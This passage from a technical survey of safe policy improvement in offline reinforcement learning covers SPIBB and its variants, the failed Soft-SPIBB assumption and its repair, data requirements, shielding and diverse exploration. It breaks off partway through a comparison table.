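| Basic RL | none | Above the baseline, but well short of the best policy and not steadily better with more data | Far below the baseline, at times even with very large logs |
| High Confidence Policy Improvement | δ = 0.9 | More cautious than Basic RL on small logs, slightly better on large ones | Nearly safe |
| Worst-case planning | δ = 0.1 | Worse than Basic RL | Too low to appear on the chart |
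| Reward adjustment | κ = 0.003 | Joint best | Below the baseline on small logs |
| SPIBB | N_∧ from 5 to 100 | Close behind the best | Safe, except for slight losses with a low threshold and 10 trajectories |
| SPIBB variant | N_∧ from 5 to 100 | Joint best | Above the baseline |

Worst-case planning failed in the same way as the robot that waited rather than cross poorly recorded ground. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most transitions, and never headed for the goal. Reward adjustment did the same when κ was 0.004 or more, and behaved like Basic RL when κ was 0.002 or less. The value of κ based on the theory behind the penalty would have been about 100.

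SPIBB was much less sensitive to its threshold, N_∧. On the grid, raising the threshold made it more cautious without making it unsafe, and with N_∧ = 20 it still came close to the best policy on large logs. Low sensitivity is useful because a user who has only a log cannot tune a method by checking its policies in the true environment, as the researchers did for every competing method.

None of these experiments tests a guarantee. At N_∧ = 100, the highest threshold Laroche and colleagues presented in their sensitivity test, the theorem's error term is about 57 for δ = 0.05, although every value on the grid lies between 0 and 1. The competing methods also ran without meaningful guarantees. Worst-case planning and reward adjustment are supposed to return the baseline unless their policy passes a safety test. Their policies failed every time, so Laroche and colleagues reported results for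 those policies without applying the test. For High Confidence Policy Improvement, δ = 0.9 means a confidence level of 10%, and the implementation chose the mixture with the best lower bound on the test data instead of testing a single candidate. The experiments do show how well the rules work with practical settings, and copying the baseline was the most reliable rule.

### When a different policy collected the data

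Laroche and colleagues repeated the gridworld test with logs from a policy that chose each of the four actions with equal probability. They kept the same baseline, but it had not generated these logs, so the safety theorem did not apply.

With data from a uniformly random policy, Basic RL improved and was safe with 100 or more trajectories. A random policy seldom tries an action only once in a state it visits often, and state-action pairs like that had caused many of the earlier failures. Reward adjustment no longer had any advantage over Basic RL, and it was harder for High Confidence Policy Improvement to beat the baseline.

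Both versions of SPIBB still did significantly better than the other methods, but they were not completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less. The original rule now slightly outperformed the variant. A random policy's rare actions are no worse on average than its common ones, so this result supports the explanation for the variant's earlier success.

### Random environments and good baselines

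A single grid may happen to suit one method, so Laroche and colleagues also generated a new environment for each of 100,000 runs. Each had 50 states and 4 actions, according to the main text (the appendix gives 25 states), and every state-action pair led to four possible next states. The only reward was 1 for reaching a final state, which the researchers placed where it was hardest to reach. They set the quality of the baseline with a number η:

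V(π_b) = η × (value of the best policy) + (1 − η) × (value of the uniformly random policy).

When the baseline is poor (η = 0.1), almost any sensible change improves on it. Basic RL and reward adjustment performed best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB copied the baseline too often on small logs but matched the other two methods on larger ones.

With a good baseline (η = 0.9), the SPIBB variant had the highest mean, followed by reward adjustment, the original SPIBB and Basic RL. The means were similar, but Laroche and colleagues judged only the two SPIBB algorithms to be safe in the worst 1% of runs. On their performance scale, the baseline scores 0 and the best policy 1. They noted that even −0.5 is a good result at η = 0.9, where it corresponds to a loss of only a twentieth of the gap between the random policy and the best one.

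Reward adjustment was unsafe in a wide range of conditions for every value of η, mainly when the baseline was good or the log was small. The SPIBB variant with a suitable threshold was safe in all of them. In the hardest case, it became slightly unsafe when the threshold was very low, but raising the threshold removed the losses and still allowed some improvement.

Later tests have largely confirmed this pattern. Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions on similar random environments with η = 0.9. After constructing each baseline, they turned one ordinary state into an extra goal, because the construction had used knowledge of the best policy. They also used a benchmark called Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline in Wet Chicken was worth 29.8 and the best policy 43.1. On both problems, methods that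 lower the estimated value of uncertain actions had the best means, especially with plenty of data. Methods that restrict the policy had the better 1%-CVaR when data were scarce, but variance propagation overtook them on the random environments with more data.

Within the restricting group, the two original SPIBB algorithms came last, behind versions with softer constraints, such as those in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which allow larger changes where there is more data. Wienhöft and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on the original grid, Wet Chicken and a problem with 376 states. In all three, the 1%-CVaR of Basic RL was well below the baseline for several log sizes. Newer methods still build on SPIBB, including the 2026 shielding method of Galesloot and colleagues. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version, SPIBB-DQN.

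### Does copying preserve the baseline's mistakes?

If the baseline regularly makes a poor choice in a state it seldom visits, SPIBB will repeat that choice, even when the log clearly shows it is poor, because the threshold depends only on the number of rows and not on their outcomes. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and in 40 trials each, the first action always failed and the second always succeeded. With N_∧ = 50, SPIBB keeps the coin toss. Joint 95% Hoeffding intervals put the first action's success rate below 0.24 and the second's above 0.76, so a rule that maximises worst-case gain would switch to the second action.

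For safe improvement, copying a mistake from the baseline is less serious than introducing a new one, because repeating it as often as the baseline does causes no loss relative to the baseline. If a change elsewhere would lead the new policy more often into the state where the baseline errs, SPIBB's estimate of that change's value includes the resulting loss, since it is calculated with the baseline's behaviour in that state. The main drawback of copying is missed improvement, which is largest when the baseline is poor and the log is small, as in the tests with η = 0.1. An organisation that has good reason to think its current policy is bad gains little from copying it.

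*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rule. An action qualifies only if it has at least N_∧ rows *and* its estimated value is at least the baseline's value in that state. If any actions qualify, the new policy chooses only among them and drops all the others, including rare ones. If none qualify, it explicitly defers to the current decision-maker. In the shop with N_∧ = 50, only B qualifies, since A's 0.50 is below the baseline's 0.512, so the new policy always chooses B. The resulting list of changes is usually short, and a doctor could review it. The method also does not need the baseline's probabilities during training, whereas SPIBB must know them or estimate them, as in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019).

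Sharma and colleagues test both methods on a problem with ten actions. Eight lead to very bad outcomes but are hard to recognise as bad from the data, one is the best, and one is mediocre but is the baseline's usual choice. SPIBB did not consistently find a safe policy on this problem. If the choice is made only once, exact copying cannot be the cause, because the rare actions do as much harm under the baseline as under the new policy. The losses must then come from errors in the copied probabilities, or from a bad action that passed the threshold and looked good in the data by chance. A higher threshold reduces the risk of choosing such an action but leaves more of the baseline unchanged.

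Deferring to the current decision-maker also leaves its mistakes in rarely seen states uncorrected. Correcting them requires more data or an assumption that links those states to better-observed ones. The original SPIBB rule has an advantage over dropping rare actions because it keeps collecting data on them. It continues to show C to 1% of visitors, so C should reach 50 rows after about 4,000 more visitors, whereas it would stay at ten under "always B".

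## How much data do the guarantees need?

If the user ignores the estimated gain, the count threshold that the SPIBB theorem requires is

N_∧ = 32 V_max² ln(2SA·2^S/δ) / (ζ²(1−γ)²).

Scholl and colleagues calculated this threshold for Wet Chicken, the boat-and-waterfall problem. It has 25 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.95, and V_max is about 20 if the values are centred on zero. Their baseline was worth 29.5 and they accepted a tolerance of 8, more than a quarter of that value. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives

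N_∧ = 32 × (20/8)² × (1/0.05)² × 25.85 ≈ 2,070,000.

SPIBB could therefore change an action's probability in a given square only after the log contained about two million trials of that action there. A log that covered all 125 state-action pairs evenly would need about 258 million steps to reach that count for each pair.

Scholl and colleagues report a threshold of 1,832,114. Their printed formula lacks the square on V_max, but this must be a misprint, because the formula as printed would give only about 103,000. With the square restored, δ = 0.95 gives their threshold, so they seem to have entered the confidence level, 1 − δ, in place of the failure probability, δ. The correct threshold is 13% higher, which strengthens their conclusion that SPIBB would return the baseline on any realistic log.

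The threshold in this formula depends only weakly on the confidence level. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the threshold by 15%, whereas halving the tolerance quadruples it. The horizon has the largest effect, because V_max usually grows with 1/(1−γ) as well. The threshold then grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so it is 10,000 times as high at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

Experiments typically use thresholds between 5 and 20. Scholl and colleagues used 7 on Wet Chicken when they tuned SPIBB for performance. With that threshold, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 4,350, although total rewards in Wet Chicken lie between 0 and 80.

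In the shop, ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 require about 438,000 rows for each offer whose probability changes. B appears in 9% of rows, so the log would need 4.9 million visitors. Taking the estimated gain into account can greatly reduce this number. If the observed rates persisted, switching A's visitors to B would have an estimated gain of 0.09, and a threshold of about 14,500 rows would be enough. B would reach it after about 161,000 visitors. The approximate paired test needed only about 2,100 visitors.

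### A budget for change

SPIBB's threshold is all or nothing. An action one row short of it keeps its baseline probability, and one more row may let it take over the state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces the threshold with a budget ε in each state. The new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a). Changing the probability of a well-observed action uses little of the budget, and changing that of a rare one uses a lot. The original SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for rare pairs and ε/2 for all others.

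The method, called Soft-SPIBB, otherwise works like SPIBB. It repeatedly evaluates the current policy in the estimated model, then finds the best policy within the budget. The exact version solves a linear program in every state. A faster version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action that offers the most improvement per unit of error, until the budget runs out. In tests on random environments, the two versions performed similarly, and the faster one took about twice as long as Basic RL.

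For the shop, one suitable error bound is e = √(2 ln(2SA/δ)/N), which is 0.10 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.98 for C at δ = 0.05. Moving a share m of visitors from A to B uses 0.43m of the budget, and moving them from A to C uses 1.08m. C's estimated advantage over A is three times B's, but moving visitors to C uses only 2.5 times as much of the budget, so the exact version uses the whole budget on C. With a budget of ε = 0.04, C's share rises from 1% to 4.7%. SPIBB with a threshold of 50 would have left C at 1% and moved everyone else to B.

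### The assumption that failed

The 2019 paper claimed that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe. Its main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) − V(π_b) ≥ [V̂(π) − V̂(π_b)] − 2‖d − d̂‖₁V_max − (1+γ)εV_max / ((1−γ)²(1−κγ)).

Here V̂ is value in the estimated model, and d and d̂ are the baseline's discounted visits to each state in the true and estimated models. The constant κ comes from an assumption that limits how fast uncertainty grows along a trajectory. For every state-action pair, the average error bound at the next pair, when the baseline chooses the next action, must be at most κ times the error bound at the current pair, with κ < 1/γ. The proof needs this assumption because errors about later states affect the estimated values of earlier ones. If uncertainty grew faster than discounting shrank it, the total error would have no useful bound.

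Scholl and colleagues found a simple environment that violates the assumption. It has a starting state with one action, which leads with equal probability to any of n final states. If the log contains N visits to the starting state, each final state has N/n visits on average. Error bounds scale with one over the square root of the count, so the average bound at the final states is at least √n times the bound at the start. Unequal counts make the ratio larger.

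The assumption therefore fails whenever √n exceeds 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, two final states are enough to violate it, because √2 is about 1.41 and 1/γ is about 1.05. Collecting more data does not help, since all the counts grow together. Scholl and colleagues also searched the random environments used in the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for every pair.

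This counterexample disproves the assumption but doesn't show that the algorithm is unsafe, because with only one action, no policy can be worse than the baseline. Soft-SPIBB may still be safe in many problems, but its main theorem can't be used to show it.

### The repaired guarantee

The 2019 paper also contained a simpler theorem that did not use the failed assumption. It applied only to policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state, a condition that Soft-SPIBB does not enforce. Scholl and colleagues corrected this theorem and added the missing condition to the algorithm:

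Σₐ π(a|s) Q̂(s,a) ≥ Σₐ π_b(a|s) Q̂(s,a) in every state s.

Q̂(s,a) is now the average total discounted reward that followed action a in state s in the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then satisfies

V(π) − V(π_b) ≥ −εG_max/(1−γ)

from every starting state, where G_max is an upper limit on the absolute total reward of a single run.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

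V(π) − V(π_b) = Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ Q(s,a) (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)).

Here Q is the baseline's true value function, and d^π(s) is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to s. Writing Q as Q̂ + (Q − Q̂) splits the inner sum into two parts. The added condition ensures that the part with Q̂ is not negative. By Hoeffding's inequality, |Q − Q̂| is at most e(s,a)G_max for all state-action pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The budget then limits the loss from the second part to εG_max in each state. The discounted visits sum to 1/(1−γ), which gives the theorem.

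This argument needs accurate value estimates for only one policy, the baseline, so its error bound has no factor of 2^S. The original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to values computed in the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues saw no justification for this, because the inequality concerns averages of independent observations. It would apply to averages of observed returns if those returns were independent, but two visits to the same state-action pair within one trajectory share later rewards, so their returns are not independent. Using only the first visit in each trajectory would avoid this problem but discard data.

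In the shop, centring the rewards on zero makes G_max equal to 0.5, and γ is 0. The policy that shows C to 4.7% of visitors has a budget of 0.04, so its loss is at most 0.02 with 95% confidence. Here, 1,000 rows were enough for the method to certify a new policy at a practical tolerance. The estimated gain is also small, at about 0.011.

In Wet Chicken, larger policy changes require much more data. G_max is 40, so a tolerance of 8 corresponds to ε = 0.01. If a state has 10,000 rows for each of two actions and δ = 0.05, the new policy may move up to about 12 percentage points of probability from one action to the other. A complete switch requires about 680,000 rows for each action.

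### What happens at meaningful confidence levels

Scholl and colleagues compared penalising methods with restricting ones, tuning each for performance. The best restricting method was a Soft-SPIBB variant whose constraint counts only increases in an action's probability. This variant has no safety theorem. Soft-SPIBB came next, followed closely by the repaired version, so the extra condition reduced performance only slightly.

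These rankings do not test the guarantees, because the tuned settings for all the soft methods included δ = 1, which means no confidence. On Wet Chicken, the repaired version also used ε = 1, which allows a loss of 800.

A second experiment used settings for which the bounds should hold in at least 99% of runs. The table gives the average value over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs on Wet Chicken, where the baseline had a value of 29.5 and the best policy 43.1. Two columns show the repaired method, the first with Hoeffding's error bound and the second with a bound that uses the variance of the returns. DUIPI is the variance-propagation method that penalises uncertain values.

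| Steps in the log | Repaired method, Hoeffding | Repaired method, variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The repaired method's lower bound is 21.5 in every row, the baseline's value minus the tolerance of 8. More data lets the policy change further but does not raise the bound. Even with a million steps, the Hoeffding version closes less than a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Halving the tolerance to 4 lowers the results at a million steps to 30.9 and 33.2. Making the failure probability ten times smaller has a much smaller effect, giving 31.9 and 34.9.

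DUIPI's bound depends on the policy it finds, so the user learns the bound only after running the method. Up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI took the baseline's most probable action in each state. Its bound reached the baseline's value at 100,000 steps, an average of 800 steps per state-action pair, and then improved quickly. But the bound relies on DUIPI's approximations, so it is less secure than the repaired theorem's bound.

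All the bounds held in every run, which suggests that they are too loose. The experiment does not fully meet the repaired theorem's conditions, because each Wet Chicken log is one unbroken trajectory with overlapping returns.

### Turning each transition into yes-or-no questions

Much of SPIBB's requirement comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for any action leading to any state. In Wet Chicken, this factor contributes 17.3 of the 25.85 in the formula. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this contribution by rewriting the model so that every step has at most two outcomes.

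Suppose an action leads to squares 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the rewritten model, the boat first goes to square 1 with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, it goes to square 2 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and to square 3 with probability 0.4. Multiplying along each path recovers the original probabilities. The intermediate steps have no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. A logged move to square 3 becomes two observations, first that the boat did not go to square 1 and then that it did not go to square 2.

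The rewritten model has more states, up to S²A, but each estimate now involves only two outcomes. The logarithm in the formula for N_∧ becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), which grows far more slowly with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a tighter version that replaces the general error bound with a quantile of the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a yes-or-no probability. Both changes affect only the proof, so the user runs the same SPIBB algorithm with a lower threshold.

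The table gives the rows required per changed pair. The last two problems have 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1.

| Problem | Original formula | Two outcomes | Two outcomes, beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet Chicken, 25 states | 2.07 million | 1.18 million | 0.87 million |
| 100 states | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 states | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues say the first change already reduces the data needed by a factor of ten at around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about five. The method requires no extra knowledge of the environment. The original formula is still better for problems with few states and many actions, including the shop.

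These thresholds are too high for ordinary experiments, so the researchers chose thresholds for the original SPIBB by hand. They then calculated the lower thresholds that give the same theoretical tolerance under the new formulas. On the 5×5 grid, the beta version started to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as the original. The reduction was similar on Wet Chicken and on a problem with 376 states.

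### Sharing data between states

The data requirement can fall even more if the analyst knows that different parts of the environment behave alike. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools the rows from all state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. If an action has 40 rows on each of five such squares, its pooled count is 200. That meets a threshold of N_∧ = 200, so the policy may change how often it takes the action on all five squares. The analyst must know which probabilities are equal but doesn't need to know their values.

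The paper also removes actions that cannot be optimal, before looking at any data. For each state, it calculates the total reward the agent could get if every random outcome were the worst possible. It then removes any action whose total would be lower than this even if every outcome were the best possible. This requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible. The paper also describes a more exact test, but checking a single state-action pair took one solver six hours, and a second solver had not finished after twelve.

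In experiments with 1,024 runs per setting, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a gridworld and on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions could reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100 in the two problems where it applied, a taxi simulation and a version of Pac-Man. The taxi problem also had shared probabilities, and using both techniques worked best on it.

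Pooling has a drawback for safety, because one bad estimate affects many states. On three of the problems, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses and kept the saving in data. The paper notes that all the losses were within the theoretical tolerance, but this is weak reassurance, because the tolerance in the taxi problem was about 2,895 with δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 200.

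Estimates can also share data when several variables describe the state and each depends on only a few others. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) gives the example of a building with three rooms in a row. The first room's next temperature depends on its own current temperature and the second room's, but not on the third's. An estimate for the first room can therefore use every logged record with matching temperatures in the first two rooms, regardless of the third.

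The errors for the separate variables add up, so each must be smaller. As a result, the number of rows each estimate needs grows with the square of the number of variables. For example, suppose eight machines stand in a ring, each either working or broken, and each machine's next condition depends on its own current condition and those of its two neighbours. Each estimate needs about 3.7 times as many rows as a state-action pair does in ordinary SPIBB. But each estimate is shared by 32 states, so a log that covers the states evenly can be about nine times shorter.

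Simão tested this method on a taxi problem with 500 states. It needed 20 trajectories to improve on the baseline, while ordinary SPIBB needed 50. With 50 trajectories, its policies had an average value of −5.94, compared with −24.36 for ordinary SPIBB and −25.91 for the baseline. In the machine problem, it could also improve on a baseline that always took the same action in each state. Ordinary SPIBB cannot do this, because the log contains only one action for each state. The analyst has to know which variables affect which, or at least the largest number that can affect any one of them. If the analyst knows only that number, a version of the algorithm learns the connections from the log.

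### Protecting several objectives

An organisation may want to improve one measure without harming others. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends Soft-SPIBB to several rewards. The user gives each reward a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. The weights alone would not protect every objective, because if the shop gave sales a high weight and refunds a low one, a large rise in sales could outweigh a rise in refunds.

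The algorithm therefore keeps Soft-SPIBB's budget and adds a constraint for each reward k:

Σₐ π(a|s) Â_k(s,a) ≥ 0 in every state s.

The advantage Â_k(s,a) estimates how much better action a is in state s than the baseline's usual behaviour, measured by reward k. By these estimates, the new policy must therefore be at least as good as the baseline on every reward in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on each reward is then at most εV_max/(1−γ). This bound holds for any choice of weights, though poor weights can make the policy less useful.

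Adding objectives requires little extra data, because the error bound depends on their number only through a logarithm. In a problem the size of Wet Chicken with δ = 0.05, going from one objective to ten raises the number of rows needed for a given error by about 27%. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of objectives. Missed improvements may be a bigger drawback, since every added constraint rules out some policies.

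Satija and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld, where it made better use of data than existing approaches, and on the treatment of sepsis with intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Their guarantee has the same form as the simpler Soft-SPIBB theorem and also uses advantages computed from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues objected in 2022 to using Hoeffding's inequality on such estimates, and their objection may therefore apply to this guarantee too.

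### Shielding from known unsafe states

SPIBB copies the baseline's dangerous actions along with its harmless ones. The shield that Galesloot and colleagues add to prevent this needs a list of target states as well as unsafe ones. It works in four steps:

1. Put an interval around each estimated transition probability. Its half-width is √(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N(s,a))), where δ_T is the total failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions.
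2. For each action, calculate the lowest probability of reaching a target before an unsafe state that these intervals allow, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. Forbid the action unless this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where the user sets θ. Share the baseline's probability for forbidden actions equally among the allowed ones.
4. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline, and keep forbidden actions at zero.

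If every state has at least one action that passes the test, then with high probability every allowed action leaves a true chance of at least 1 − θ of reaching the target safely. But the guarantee does not limit the policy's total risk to θ, because step 2 assumes the safest behaviour after the current action. For example, with θ = 0.2 the shield allows an action with a 15% chance of disaster if the agent could proceed without risk afterwards. A policy that takes such an action ten times in a row has about an 80% chance of disaster. SPIBB's improvement guarantee now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline instead of the original one.

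The researchers ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four problems, with θ set to 0.01 on a Pac-Man problem with 117,649 states and to 0.2 on the other three. On small logs, the shielded methods generally had better averages and better worst runs than the unshielded methods. With enough data, the two kinds of method performed similarly. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every log size. On an 8×8 frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies trained on small logs avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

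Part of this advantage comes from extra information that the unshielded methods did not have. The guarantee is also weakest on small logs, where the shield helped most. The frozen lake has up to 768 possible transitions, so with a total failure probability of 0.1, the half-width for a pair with 100 rows is 0.22. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,900 rows. When the intervals are wide, some states may have no action that passes the test. The implementation then allows the action closest to passing and any others almost as close, and the theorem no longer applies.

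## How can the next data be collected without losing performance?

An organisation that improves its policy repeatedly learns each new policy from data that the previous ones produced, which can hold back later improvements. Importance-sampling estimates have low variance for candidates that resemble the behaviour policy and high variance for others, so similar candidates pass safety tests more easily. Once the organisation deploys one of them, the next log again covers mainly similar policies. The logs may therefore never contain enough evidence for a much better but very different policy to pass.

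Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, pointed out this bias and proposed deploying several safe policies at once. Random actions would also broaden the log, but each one risks a loss. Their method, Diverse Exploration, instead relies on there being different policies that perform about equally well. For example, on a 4×4 grid that also allows diagonal moves, two policies of similar quality can choose different moves in nine squares.

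### Deploying every policy that passes

Each iteration of Diverse Exploration has five steps:

1. Collect n trajectories, divided equally among the policies in use, and record which policy produced each one.
2. Add one fifth of each policy's trajectories to a training set and the rest to a test set. Both sets keep their earlier trajectories.
3. Learn one candidate from the full training set and the others from resampled versions of it. The resampling draws separately from each past iteration, so every iteration stays represented.
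4. Test each candidate on the test set with Student's t-test. The value to beat, ρ₋, is a lower confidence bound on the average return of the trajectories in that set.
5. Deploy all the candidates that pass. If none do, keep the current policies.

With only one candidate per iteration, this is close to the repeated form of High Confidence Policy Improvement, which Cohen and colleagues used for comparison.

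### Why equal shares?

Suppose two safe policies can collect data, and the next iteration will test two candidates. Data from the first policy would give the candidates' estimates variances of 1 and 9, and data from the second would give 9 and 1. The average variance is 5 whichever policy collects the data, but using only one policy gives one candidate a large advantage. If each policy collects half the data, both estimates have a variance of 5.

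The organisation can't calculate the ideal division in advance, because it hasn't yet learned the next candidates. Let k* be the unknown division of n trajectories among m policies that makes the candidates' variances most alike. The first theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that equal division has the smallest possible worst-case distance from k*:

‖k_equal − k*‖₁ ≤ 2n − 2n/m.

If a single policy picked at random collects all n trajectories, the average distance from k* equals the maximum distance under equal division, and the distance can reach 2n. For 100 trajectories and two policies, the distance is at most 100 with equal division, while with a single policy it averages 100 and can reach 200.

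This theorem measures the distance between divisions, not the differences between variances. Jensen's inequality gives a more direct result. The spread of the variances is a convex function of the division, so the spread under equal division is never larger than the average spread under single policies.

According to the second theorem, equal division gives the candidates the same average variance as would be expected if one randomly chosen policy collected all the data. But confidence bounds depend on standard deviations, which in the example change from 1 and 3 to 2.24 for both candidates, so the average width rises by 12%. Equal division makes unfamiliar candidates easier to confirm and familiar ones harder.

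Different importance weights can avoid this problem. Diverse Exploration divides by each trajectory's propensity under the policy that produced it, but the analyst could instead divide by its average propensity under all the deployed policies. Suppose one shop policy shows A to 90% of visitors and B to 10%, another does the reverse, and both offers sell half the time. When estimating the value of "always A", the variance per row is 0.31 with data from the first policy and 4.75 with data from the second. If each policy collects half the data, the variance per row is 2.53 with the original weights, but at most 0.75 with the averaged propensities.

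### Results on three tasks

Cohen and colleagues ran both methods 50 times on the 4×4 grid, with 40 trajectories per iteration. Diverse Exploration had higher average returns from the seventh iteration onward and finished at 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the single-policy method. It took an average of 16 iterations to confirm an optimal policy, compared with 22 for the single-policy method, so it needed 240 fewer trajectories. It confirmed an optimal policy in all 50 runs, while the single-policy method did so in 45.

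The table gives the average total return over a run, which is higher when improvement comes sooner. Acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing itself upward.

| Task | Single policy | Diverse Exploration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 605.0 | 675.6 | 12% |
| Mountain car | 362.0 | 381.3 | 5% |
| Acrobot | 417.1 | 430.1 | 3% |

All three differences were statistically significant. On mountain car and acrobot, each candidate was a mixture that gave an earlier policy a weight of 0.9, which left little room for diversity. On the grid, the weight was 0.3.

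The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied data, because Diverse Exploration also tests more candidates and so has more chances to find a good one. A version that tested as many candidates but deployed only the best would separate the two effects.

### How strong is the safety guarantee?

In all three tasks, fewer than 5% of the policies that passed were unsafe. But several features of the method weaken its formal guarantee.

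The t-test is approximate, and the method uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to handle multiple testing. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted policies that are unsafe, rather than the chance of accepting any unsafe policy. If every iteration accepted 19 good policies and one bad one, the false discovery rate would be 5%, even though a bad policy was always in use. The accepted policies share the trajectories equally, so the bad one would run only 5% of them. That may be acceptable to an organisation concerned with total losses, but it is less reassuring if a single bad policy could do serious harm.

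The value to beat, ρ₋, is also low, because it is a lower bound on past performance and the test set includes trajectories from much older policies. If returns had risen steadily from 0.3 to 0.7, the average would be about 0.5 and ρ₋ would be lower than that. A candidate with an expected return of 0.5 could then pass, even though that is 0.2 below the newest policies.

Finally, Diverse Exploration keeps its old test trajectories, as the repeated runs of High Confidence Policy Improvement did, so later candidates depend on earlier test results. Testing only on new trajectories would remove this dependence, but on the grid it would leave 32 test trajectories per iteration, whereas keeping the old ones gives 640 after twenty iterations. Cho and colleagues' noisy selection limits a similar dependence when an analyst searches and tests on the same data, but Diverse Exploration has no such protection.

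### When there are few good alternatives

Diverse Exploration helps little if all good policies are alike. In a corridor with the goal at one end, for instance, every improvement means moving towards the goal more often. Diversity also tends to shrink as policies approach the optimum. On the grid, there were fewer policies at higher quality levels, and they differed less from one another.

In such cases, Cohen and colleagues' method can still do worse than the single-policy method if it tests several candidates, although they argue that the two then behave the same way. With ten candidates and a 5% limit, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts all ten if every p-value is at most 0.05, but a lone good candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.005, whereas the single-policy method would accept it at 0.05.

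### Varying a neural network's parameters

*Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods* (Cohen, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to neural networks. Policy gradient methods estimate which small change in a network's parameters would raise its return, make that change, and repeat. The extension collects data with the main policy and several slightly altered copies. If the copies behave differently, their gradient estimates are less correlated, so the average is less noisy.

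The method measures differences in behaviour with a matrix F, the Fisher information, which describes how parameter changes affect action probabilities. For small changes u and v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two altered policies is approximately

½(u − v)ᵀF(u − v) = ½uᵀFu + ½vᵀFv − uᵀFv.

Two changes u and v to the main policy are conjugate if uᵀFv = 0. If two copies are made with conjugate changes and each has a divergence of 0.2 from the main policy, their divergence from each other is therefore 0.4. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if pairs in opposite directions are excluded, the leading conjugate changes maximise the total divergence among a given number of copies. The method also uses the opposite of each change. The copies need almost no extra computation because the optimiser already computes conjugate directions when it updates the main policy.

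The method was tested against an unmodified policy gradient method and random parameter changes on three simulated robots, with 20 or 40 copies and ten runs each. Its average performance, including that of the altered copies, was significantly better than that of either alternative on two robots, and higher but not significantly so on the third.

This version only limits each copy's divergence from the main policy, initially to 0.1 or 0.2. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.2 allows a copy to move up to about 32% of its action probability on average. It has no statistical safety test, so it gives no confidence level for the resulting loss.

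### Waiting for clear evidence of improvement

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), designed for tasks such as ranking search results. SEA deploys only one policy at a time, starting with the baseline, and uses the result of each decision to update a second policy that it has not yet deployed. It deploys this second policy once the lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the upper bound for the policy in use. The new policy then produces the data for further updates.

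Under SEA's safety theorem, the probability of deploying a policy worse than the current one at any given time t is at most 2δ, or 10% at δ = 0.05. This guarantee covers a single round, and the experiments ran for up to ten million, so it does not ensure that a whole run is safe. The bounds also assume that the policy does not depend on the test data, but SEA learns and tests on the same log.

In simulations on three classification datasets and three ranking datasets, SEA never performed worse than the baseline. Deploying improved policies could also help later learning. On one ranking dataset with noise-free clicks, SEA reached a ranking score of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for a method that learned only from the baseline's log.

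When clicks were nearly random, SEA never deployed a new policy on any ranking dataset. The table compares its final scores with those of an online method that explored without a safety rule.

| Dataset | SEA | Online method |
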